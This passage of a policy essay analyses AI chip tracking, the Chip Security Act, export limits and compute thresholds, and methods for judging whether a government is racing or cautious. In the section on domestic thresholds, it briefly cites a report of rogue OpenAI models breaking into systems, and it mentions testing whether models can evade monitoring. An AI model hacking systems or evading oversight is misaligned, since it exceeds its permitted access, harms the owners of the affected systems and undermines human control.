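| On-site inspection | The chip is in the building that day | Expensive, and the owner may have warning |
| Video inspection | Something that looks like the chip is on camera | The owner can stage or fake the footage |
| Company attestation | The company says where the chip is | Depends on the company's honesty and knowledge |

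Inspectors don't have to examine every chip. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing and an inspector checks for 60 of them, chosen at random by serial number, the chance that all 60 are there is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. The difficulty is sending inspectors repeatedly to hundreds of sites in dozens of countries when BIS is already struggling to keep up. Pings cost less than inspections and, according to CSET, scale better to large numbers of chips.

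Cost estimates are hard to compare. IAPS thinks a software-only scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, which is trivial compared with the price of the chips. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". The two estimates may cover different things, because CSET's preferred system also needs inspectors and someone to track where each chip is supposed to be.

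CSET considers that last task essential. If each owner were responsible for reporting on its own chips, a chip could go untracked once a dishonest owner bought it. CSET therefore wants one body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties, to know every chip's intended location however often it changes hands. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) argued that BIS could use its existing powers to demand notice of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership. Some of this could therefore begin without a new law.

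CSET is more guarded about location checks than most campaigners on either side. It expects the checks to help enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but it says they have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention. This seems about right, because a smuggler who has to steal keys or keep his customers offline has higher costs and fewer customers but may well continue smuggling.

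The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate bipartisan bill, would reward whistleblowers who tell BIS about smuggling. People inside the trade can report things that landmarks can't detect, such as a false end user. The bill would suit both camps for much the same reasons as chip tracking, and it wouldn't require any changes to the chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The term covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and the accepted options include inspections, company attestations and pings, according to Newsroom America. The Commerce Department would choose among them. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the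 day the act becomes law.

The range of options matters because, under company attestations, smugglers' front companies would be reporting on themselves. Inspections can also be weak. The bill calls them "periodic", and Rehman objects that this doesn't mean random. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can borrow chips for the day or move incriminating equipment elsewhere.

Rehman also compares the deadlines with those in the version of May 2025:

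| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failures to BIS | 180 days | 1 year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Adoption of stronger mechanisms judged appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the study |

If the act became law in December 2026, the first checks might not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030. Amodei supports chip controls because he expects the critical period for AI by 2030 at the latest. On this schedule, the stronger checks would arrive just as that period ended. Commerce could act sooner than these outer limits.

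The reporting duty, however, became broader. The original bill required companies to notify BIS if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or that somebody had tampered with it. The March version would require Commerce to write a rule requiring a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. Companies would first get a reasonable time to repair a faulty mechanism. The change suits pings because it makes a chip's failure to respond reportable even when the company has no evidence of smuggling. How useful the reports are will depend on how long Commerce allows for repairs.

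Supporters have tried to pass the act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 senators prepared to include the act in a package of amendments with the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. *Tech* (2026), from the office of Senator Jim Banks, noted that Democrats had just voted against opening debate on the defence bill because of its price and the Iran war, which are unrelated to chips.

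On December 3, shortly before Huang's hearing, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed the three measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Politico considered the endorsement significant. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. Faisal describes the act as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for chips shipped abroad. The word "or" lets Commerce accept a company's own stock records instead of location tracking. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, said that any chip that leaves the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

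### Feasibility and backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association's claim that chip tracking might be infeasible now looks less plausible. Foster recalled that Nvidia's staff thought it was easy, though this is one man's account of private talks. Stronger evidence came on November 30, 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and Nvidia says it will continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

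Nvidia has shown that it can locate the chips of customers who cooperate. The association could still fairly call the technology untested against people trying to deceive it. Fleet Intelligence also leaves gaps, because a reseller that isn't a neocloud doesn't have to install it, and a smuggler can divert chips before anyone switches them on. Nvidia has a conflict of interest, since it chose where the requirement applies and earns money from every sale. CSET wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers to avoid this conflict.

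Security experts worry that attackers could exploit a tracking feature. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that the bill as introduced might let hackers obtain the locations of chips in American military systems, or even disable the chips. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the NSA developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Within a year, a researcher at AT&T had found a serious flaw in the access mechanism.

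The comparison is only partly fair. Clipper was designed to give officials access to private conversations, while a landmark measures little more than a rough distance. The center also objects that tracking needs extra components and power, but a firmware update doesn't. The center's general warning does apply to pings, because a flaw in software that every customer must install would affect all of their systems. A central list of who owns which chips, and where they are, would also be an obvious target for spies.

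China has raised the same fear. In 2025 it summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fall within the American limits on sales to China. A hawk who wants China to have no American chips may not mind if Beijing refuses to buy them, but losing other customers would matter more. If buyers in the Gulf or Southeast Asia also suspected backdoors, some would turn to Chinese suppliers, and America would lose both the sales and the chance to track the chips.

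The main reply comes from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it quotes, from a text that predates the March amendments, only bars anyone from reading the act as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) Under that clause, Nvidia could still add a kill switch, and Congress could ask for one later.

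### Chips at home, off switches and treaties

The March version covers only chips that leave the United States or move between foreign owners. This suits American labs, which would not have to tell the government where their computers are. Cautious people who want limits on domestic training would need that information, because officials cannot enforce a limit on compute without knowing who has it. Hawks have a weaker reason to include domestic chips, which is that a smuggler can buy them in America and ship them out without applying for a licence. But few supporters of racing would welcome a federal register of American labs' hardware, so whether the policy covers domestic chips is a deciding setting.

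Hawks and people who want an international agreement would also differ over who should have access to the data. A hawk would probably be content if only BIS and the intelligence agencies could see it, and might prefer that allies could not. Someone who wanted to use the system for an international agreement would want a body that other countries trust to hold at least some of the records. The bill lets Commerce record where each exported advanced chip is and who uses it, but doesn't require it to. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

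The ability to disable chips remotely divides opinion within both camps. A hawk might want to switch off a smuggled chip in Shenzhen, and a cautious person might want to stop a dangerous training run in California, but each would worry about someone else controlling the switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes a RAND proposal in which a chip could do only a limited amount of processing on each licence before needing a new one. Such a chip would eventually stop even if its owner kept it offline, which solves the main problem with pings. But chips in hospitals and power stations would also stop if the renewal system failed.

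Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips and have the system check for a licence before a chip could connect. That would turn a tool for finding chips into one for controlling their use. Whether it served racing or caution would depend on who needed a licence and what could make them lose it. The requirement would be a stronger export control if it applied only abroad, but it could give the government the power to slow an American lab if it also applied at home.

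Verifying an international agreement to limit training would require much more from the technology than enforcing export controls does. Inspectors would have to know how many chips each country had and what the chips were doing, and a ping shows neither. Chips could periodically record traces of their work for inspectors to compare later with the developer's account of a training run, but that check would also miss any chip left out of the inventory. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, an inventory based on legal sales and domestic production would have missed about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025.

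Beijing would also have no reason to trust a system in which an American company held the keys and an American agency ran the landmarks, and Washington would want equivalent checks on Huawei's chips. Both governments might accept landmarks in neutral countries and a published protocol that their own engineers could examine. These choices are easy to make while a system is being designed and would hardly weaken it against smugglers. The act doesn't require any of them, and a hawk who opposes a treaty with China might see their absence as an advantage.

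## Limits on computing power

Tracking a chip's location is useful only if there are rules about who may use it. Such rules are called compute controls, a term that covers two policies aimed at different groups. Export limits restrict the chips that a rival can buy. Domestic thresholds impose extra duties on a country's own developers once they train a model with more than a stated amount of compute.

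Someone who favours racing can consistently support export limits and oppose domestic thresholds. People who favour caution usually want the thresholds, and many also support export limits, either because a lead might give more time or because they want fewer labs to have the hardware. Two people who both favour "controlling compute" may therefore agree on little beyond limiting exports to China.

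### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security gives AI chips a score called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length.

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips generally work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the length gives much the same score whichever format the manufacturer quotes. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* gives the speed of Nvidia's H200 as 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is

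989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

On 8-bit numbers it manages 1,979 trillion, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832 again. The H20 does 148 trillion at 16 bits:

148 × 16 = 2,368.

Since October 2023, a chip with a score of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China, and so have many chips that score between 2,400 and 4,800. The H20 scores 32 points below the lower threshold. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* recounts how Nvidia deliberately designed its chips for China to fall just under each new limit. The original rules of October 2022 covered a chip only if it also exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia gave the H800 slower connections.

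The score also doesn't account for memory. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 has 15% of the H200's processing score but more than 80% of its memory speed (4 terabytes a second against 4.8). It is therefore a poor chip for training a large model but a fairly good one for running it.

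### Export limits since 2022

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes the purpose of the 2022 rules as slowing China's military modernisation by restricting the hardware behind advanced AI. That is a racing aim, but people who want fewer labs to have such hardware could also support the rules.

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended the limits to most of the world. Trusted allies got easier access to chips, countries of concern faced near-certain refusal, and all other countries got a quota. The framework also controlled exports of model weights, based mainly on how much compute was used to train the model. It served racing and caution more evenly than any other American export rule, because it kept most of the world's compute in friendly countries and treated powerful models as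 something that shouldn't spread without permission.

Four months later Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the framework. Gupta and Reddie point out that the department objected that the framework burdened industry and harmed diplomacy, but did not address the dangers that had justified it. There was also a racing argument for withdrawal, since a country with a small quota of American chips might have turned to Huawei.

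The administration then began allowing chip sales to China. It had required a licence for the H20 since April 2025, but in August it approved sales on condition that the government receive 15% of the proceeds. In December Trump allowed sales of the far more powerful H200 in return for 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the chips travelled from Taiwan through the United States to China.

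The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law. Until then, officials refused such exports by default. Now they review applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The scores listed below for Huawei's Ascend 910C and Nvidia's newer B200 are rough and based on speed comparisons in Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026).

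| Chip | Processing score | Below the 21,000 ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | Yes |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | Chinese-designed |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | about 40,000 | No |

The MI325X is 1% below the ceiling, and the rule mentions it by name. Officials seem to have chosen the products first and then set the ceiling.

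An exporter must show that American customers won't wait longer for their chips, and that its total shipments to China won't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and several other countries. These conditions protect American supply and guard against military use. None of them requires the buyer to test its models for dangerous abilities, which a cautious government might have demanded in return for the hardware.

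The rule also treats a Chinese company differently depending on where it builds. Officials will consider an application for a data centre in China on its merits, but they still presume refusal for a data centre that the same company owns in Malaysia.

Two bills in Congress would tighten these limits. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a role in decisions about selling AI chips to countries such as China. According to an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office, the version that senators prepared for the annual defence bill in July 2026 would also ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, for 18 months instead of the original two years. The MATCH Act would press American allies, most importantly the Netherlands and Japan, to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. Neither bill was yet law, even with Tim Scott's endorsement.

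### Domestic thresholds

The best-known domestic threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. A developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) had to tell the federal government about the training, the results of its safety tests and its protection of the weights. The order was aimed at the next generation of models, and probably no released model had exceeded the threshold when Biden signed it.

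The reporting rule ended when Trump rescinded the order, but California and New York have since put the same number into law.

| Rule | Threshold | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10²⁶ | Report training, safety tests and security to the federal government |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish information about new models, report serious incidents to the state |
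| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California, with faster incident reports |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |

California and New York reserve their heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares university laboratories and small firms. Illinois has also passed a law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of the rules in the table caps the compute a developer may use. The rules hardly slow a lab down, so a supporter of racing can accept them, but they give a cautious person little more than information.

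A threshold also determines only which models and companies a law covers. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the OpenAI models' break-in that summer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers the veto a mistake.

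One large advantage of compute as a test is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas nobody can examine a model's abilities until it exists. The federal government has nevertheless moved to judging finished models, using cyber tests instead of compute in Executive Order 14409.

### How quickly a data centre reaches 10²⁶

To find out how much compute China's big sites have, Cottier and Bye bought satellite pictures of a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and examined the cooling equipment on the roofs. The size of this equipment shows how much heat the buildings can get rid of, and so how much power the computers inside can draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs were in operation there.

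That adds up to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

An H100 does the same 989.5 trillion operations a second as an H200. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40% of full speed. If the whole Horinger site worked on one model, it would reach the threshold in

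10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.1 million seconds,

or 36 days. Across the confidence interval, the answer runs from 21 to 81 days. The same sum for three sizes of cluster gives:

| Cluster | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 H100s | 37 days | 1 year |
| Horinger (81,000 H100-equivalents) | 3.6 days | 36 days |
| Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million) | 6 hours | 2.6 days |

A Chinese lab with one large domestic site could therefore train a model that crosses the American threshold, even if awkward software halved the chips' efficiency and the job took ten weeks. But it could not run as many large experiments as an American lab with Colossus 2, or serve as many customers while training the model.

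Chinese labs are moving to Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says these chips already run popular models and are beginning to train some. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible. It is plausible on arithmetic alone, since the cluster would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 11 weeks if each chip matched a 910C. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

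### Where China's compute comes from

Export limits seem to have had their clearest effect on Chinese manufacturing. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls restrict the inputs it most needs in order to expand. One is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei will have one-eleventh as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia, and that Nvidia will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together give Nvidia about 100 times as much computing power. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would still produce only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

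This is good evidence that China can't soon replace American chips with its own, and it explains why the MATCH Act targets machinery. It also shows how much chip sales could weaken the limits on China's computing power. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s (about 37 Horingers) in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce by itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But under the rule's 50% cap, the exporter would first have to ship six million in the United States.

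Renting is the other gap in the limits on China's computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign cloud computing available to China at 1 million H100-equivalents this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That is 12 times Horinger's capacity now and nearly 35 times next year, all of it in other countries. A hawk who wants to slow Chinese labs should probably worry about renting at least as much as about smuggling. Renting has one advantage for a cautious person, because the cloud company could see unusually large training runs and shut them off.

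### Doing more with less compute

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computing, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) explains.

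As training methods improve, models of a given ability can fall below a fixed threshold. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for that ability to a third every year. A model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations in late 2023, when Biden signed his order, would take 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later. That is below even the European threshold, and about 300 H100s could train the model in a year.

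The disclosure points to a gap in the state laws. If Anthropic trained one model above the threshold, it still counts as a frontier developer in California, but duties that apply to individual models would not cover most of its recent releases. The EU's lower threshold probably covers more of them, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. Lawmakers could instead keep lowering the threshold, but the laws would then cover more and more models that are of no regulatory interest.

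The effect of Kaplan's figures on the case for export limits is less clear. If a leading model needs under 10²⁶ operations, Horinger could train one in about a month despite a ban on better chips. Gupta and Reddie raise a similar objection, citing published cases in which Chinese firms trained strong models, Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1, on chips the export rules allowed.

But labs need compute for more than the final training run. Finding better methods takes many experiments, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) also points out that many new methods help more as training runs get larger. In his invented example, one method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations 4 times as efficient.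 He is writing about how fast AI could improve itself, and thinks this pattern matters little to that question. For export limits, the pattern means that a lab short of chips may gain less from the same discovery than a lab with plenty, so efficiency does not simply cancel the American advantage.

Efficient methods also don't help a lab that has too few chips to serve many customers at once. The evidence suggests that export limits are better at keeping China's AI industry small than at preventing China from gaining any particular AI capability. Supporters of racing could be content with that, but a cautious person has less reason to be content if they support the limits to stop a dangerous model from being built.

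Gupta and Reddie go further and argue that compute is the wrong thing to measure if the concern is weapons. Ukraine's military runs small models on modest Nvidia hardware, about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training models to identify radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. No compute limit under discussion would restrict either. This is a strong objection to using export limits as arms control, but it has little bearing on what cautious people worry about most, a very capable general model that nobody can control.

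Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods, but it doesn't measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring other risks. He would rather combine tests of the finished model with checks on whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI.

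### Whether the limits bind at home

The United States currently restricts what Chinese labs may buy and asks American labs to file reports. A supporter of racing would choose this arrangement. Limits that also slowed American labs would move American policy towards caution, but until recently no serious American bill had proposed any.

On December 7, 2026, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would limit the share of a lab's compute that goes into AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models to build their successors. It would also let the state add limits on capabilities later. Mowshowitz endorses the bill, although he says he would have rejected one like it a year earlier for fear of clumsy enforcement.

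A limit on the share of compute that a lab may use for capabilities research becomes less restrictive as the lab buys more chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a lab cuts this share from 66% to 20%. If the lab had a million H100-equivalents, the amount used for capabilities research would fall from 660,000 to 200,000. Once the lab's total reached 3.3 million, 20% would again be 660,000. Unless the state lowers the percentage as the lab grows, the limit only delays the return to the earlier amount, and the delay is shorter if the lab expands faster.

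Most supporters of racing would object that Californian law does not bind Chinese labs, which is true, but 200,000 H100-equivalents is still two and a half times Horinger's computing power. They might have a stronger objection about other American labs, which could do their research in another state if the law let them. Dean and Larsen's approach still has a commercial attraction, because a lab can use the computers it takes off research to serve paying customers, so a slower lab would not necessarily be poorer.

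### What the limits can be traded for

The H20 and H200 deals showed that an American president will loosen export limits in exchange for money. If an H200 sells for $30,000, the government's 25% share is $7,500 per chip, or $22.5 billion on three million chips. That gives the Treasury an interest in sales that another part of the government is supposed to restrict. Gupta and Reddie think the limits were easy to bargain away because Washington had never defined the harm they were meant to prevent. Nobody had to show that the harm had become less likely before loosening the limits.

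Selling chips to China for revenue benefits the exporter and the Treasury but does little for either camp. Hawks see the US lead shrink, unless they accept the argument that sales keep China dependent on US technology. For people who favor caution, the sale adds computing power to a close race without adding safeguards.

The camps disagree about trading chips for something other than money. A cautious person might give China more chips in return for inspections of its largest data centres, or a shared rule against the most dangerous experiments. The limits are more useful for that purpose if a president can lift them quickly. A hawk who thinks any such promise from Beijing is worthless would want the limits written into law so that a president couldn't lift them. The AI Overwatch Act is closer to the hawk's position, since it would make it harder to trade Blackwell chips for either revenue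 or a treaty. But its ban would last only 18 months, so a president could try again in 2028.

### Whether they could become a mutual limit

A limit that bound both countries would be the most cautious use of these tools and the hardest to enforce. Kaplan's figures made enforcement look even harder. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called them "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Such agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ operations, 8,000 H100s can train one in a year. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been diverted to China to fill about 80 clusters of that size.

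Another user, Vladimir Nesov, is more hopeful in his reply. He thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations. If Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ and methods have since become three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶ to match it. These figures are a well-informed outsider's guesses, but he is right that the answer depends on how much compute the truly dangerous abilities require, which nobody has established.

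American labs could begin with a limit among themselves. Pachocki proposes that each lab promise not to pass an agreed level until its ability to understand and monitor its models reaches a matching milestone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already reports how the company divides its compute, and the company expects those figures to shift if labs agree to slow down together.

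Somebody would have to check the reports. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job its chips run, including the hours used and the type of work. They concede that a company determined to cheat could get around this, but think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a lab with a million H100-equivalents could hide 60,000 of them. At 40% of full speed, those chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in seven weeks.

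## Four ways to classify a policy

Adopting any of these four tools does not by itself show whether a government is racing or cautious. Someone can still classify the policy by its wording, the motives of the people who adopted it, its likely effects, or how they chose the settings that determine whether it favors racing or caution. These methods need different evidence and often give different results for the same policy.

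### By stated purpose

The text of a policy is the easiest evidence to get. CSET's *ETO AGORA* is a large archive of AI laws, bills and standards that anyone can search by theme. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes the 77 themes used to tag each document. They fall under five headings: the risks a document deals with, the harms it is meant to prevent, the methods it uses, the rewards and penalties for compliance, and the fields in which people use the AI. One person reads the whole document and picks the themes, and another checks the choices. When separate teams tagged the same 21 documents, their agreement was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For some themes it was as low as 0.43.

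None of the five headings covers competition between countries, so the tags can't directly show that a policy is racing. The taggers also consider only operative text, meaning the provisions with legal effect, and skip the passages where sponsors give their reasons. This matters a lot for the Chip Security Act. The May 2025 version, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), opens with a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion. In it, the sponsors say they want American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide, hope to "bolster the competitiveness of the United States", and suggest that chip tracking could lead to looser export controls and larger shipments. Supporters of either racing or caution could have written the operative sections. Taggers who skip the opening avoid its rhetoric but also miss the bill's only stated purpose.

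In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) score documents instead of tagging them. Their program measures how closely a text relates to five subjects, each made up of weighted items.

| Subject | Items and weights |
|---|---|
| National security | Military uses 20%, critical infrastructure 20%, export controls 15%, foreign influence and espionage 15%, cyber defence 15%, coordination between agencies and allies 15% |
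| Safety and security | Testing 25%, incident reporting 15%, cybersecurity 15%, human oversight 15%, whistleblower protection 10%, outside audits 10%, physical and individual safety 10% |
| Industrial policy | Workforce 25%, research and investment 20%, manufacturing and supply chains 20%, computing infrastructure 15%, energy 10%, global competitiveness 10% |
| Civil and human rights | Consumer protection 20%, privacy 20%, bias 20%, accessibility 15%, due process 15%, transparency 10% |
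| Antitrust | Market concentration 30%, mergers 20%, enforcement capacity 20%, interoperability 15%, data sharing 10%, exclusionary conduct 5% |

The program cuts a document into overlapping pieces of 200 words. A language model turns each piece, and the definition of each item, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program measures how well the lists match. For each item it keeps the best match anywhere in the document. The score for a subject is the weighted average of those matches. On safety and security, California's SB 53 gets

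0.25 × 55.7 + 0.15 × (62.7 + 53.9 + 52.6) + 0.10 × (58.3 + 47.7 + 53.8) ≈ 55.3

out of 100. The weights are partly the researchers' own judgement, since the experts they interviewed found the numbers too abstract to criticise.

Of the five subjects, the closest to racing is national security, which the researchers define to include keeping America's lead in the AI race, and the closest to caution is safety and security. The two overlap heavily. The 20 documents the researchers picked as models of safety policy scored slightly higher on national security (about 55) than on safety (about 53). Carvão and colleagues interpret the overlap as evidence that AI policies usually pursue several aims at once. They are probably right, but the method may exaggerate the overlap. Most scores fall between 40 and 65, partly because language models of this kind can compress differences.

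Chatbots that applied the same rubric separated safety from national security much more sharply. Six of them scored SB 53 between 50 and 79 on safety but no higher than 12.5 on national security, where the program gave it 51. In a larger test on 883 documents, the program and two of the chatbots disagreed mainly about which documents belonged under safety and which under national security. This distinction is the closest to the one between caution and racing, and how a document is classified depends on which system scores it.

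The program also matches topics without checking whether a clause supports or opposes them, so a clause that forbade compulsory testing would still earn points for testing. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which set out to stop states from regulating AI, scores 49 on safety, while the part of the AI Action Plan about evaluating frontier models for national security risks scores only 46.

A better program could fix that, but it would still rely on words that sponsors chose to win votes. In December 2024 five senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, whose title suggests racing. The bill dealt exclusively with extreme threats, such as biological and nuclear ones, according to the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial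 Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), it would have set up a federal safety office to evaluate models, made developers test them with simulated attacks, and banned the deployment of risky ones. Most cautious bills since then have proposed less. The sponsors had reason to expect the title to help, and it might help even more now, judging by the headline of Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026).

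*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes a related tactic that they call subsystem shopping. Sponsors attach a new issue to whichever established policy area will cause them the least trouble, such as insurance instead of criminal justice. The evidence comes from a survey of state legislative offices, which 129 answered (about 2% of those invited), and from case studies of laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. This is limited evidence about Congress in 2026, but a sponsor there who needs votes from both parties has the same incentive.

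Reading more documents doesn't solve the problem. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined how 684 federal documents covered 24 kinds of AI risk. System security, robustness and governance failures came up more often than most economic and environmental risks. But the collection includes proposals as well as laws, so a bill that died in committee counts as much as a law in force. The researchers present their figures as a measure of attention, not of effective governance. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which draws on the same archive, warns that such patterns reflect the "priorities and framing conventions" of the archived documents.

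### By motive

A policy is evidence of a motive only if a government with that motive would be more likely to adopt it than a government without that motive. To use this method, an observer needs to estimate how likely a racing government would be to adopt each policy and how likely a cautious one would be. The observer then divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the prior odds that the government is racing rather than cautious by the result.

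Suppose that an observer starts with even odds that a government is racing or cautious. She thinks that a racing government would be 80% likely to adopt each of four dual-serving policies and a cautious government 70% likely. Each policy multiplies the odds of racing by 80/70, or about 1.14. After all four, the odds are

(80/70)⁴ ≈ 1.71 to 1,

which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 63%. She has learned very little from four major policies.

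Now suppose she sees only one decision, which a racing government would make 60% of the time and a cautious government 10% of the time. Ruling out any delay to a new model's release might be such a decision. The odds of racing become 6 to 1, and its probability rises to 86%. She would need 14 dual-serving policies to move the odds that far.

Policies that a government doesn't adopt are evidence too. With the same figures, a racing government leaves out any given one of the four policies 20% of the time, and a cautious government 30% of the time. A missing policy therefore multiplies the odds of racing by 20/30, which lowers the probability from 50% to 40%. An adopted policy changes the probability less, because both kinds of government usually adopt it. People who list a government's policies as proof of its motives rarely mention the ones it didn't adopt.

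The calculation relies on two assumptions. One is that, once the observer knows the motive, the adoption of one policy does not make the others more likely. In practice, policies are often bundled, as when senators tried to attach the three chip bills to the defence bill. If all four policies pass or fail as a package, with the same chances of 80% and 70%, they count as a single piece of evidence and raise the probability of racing only to 53%.

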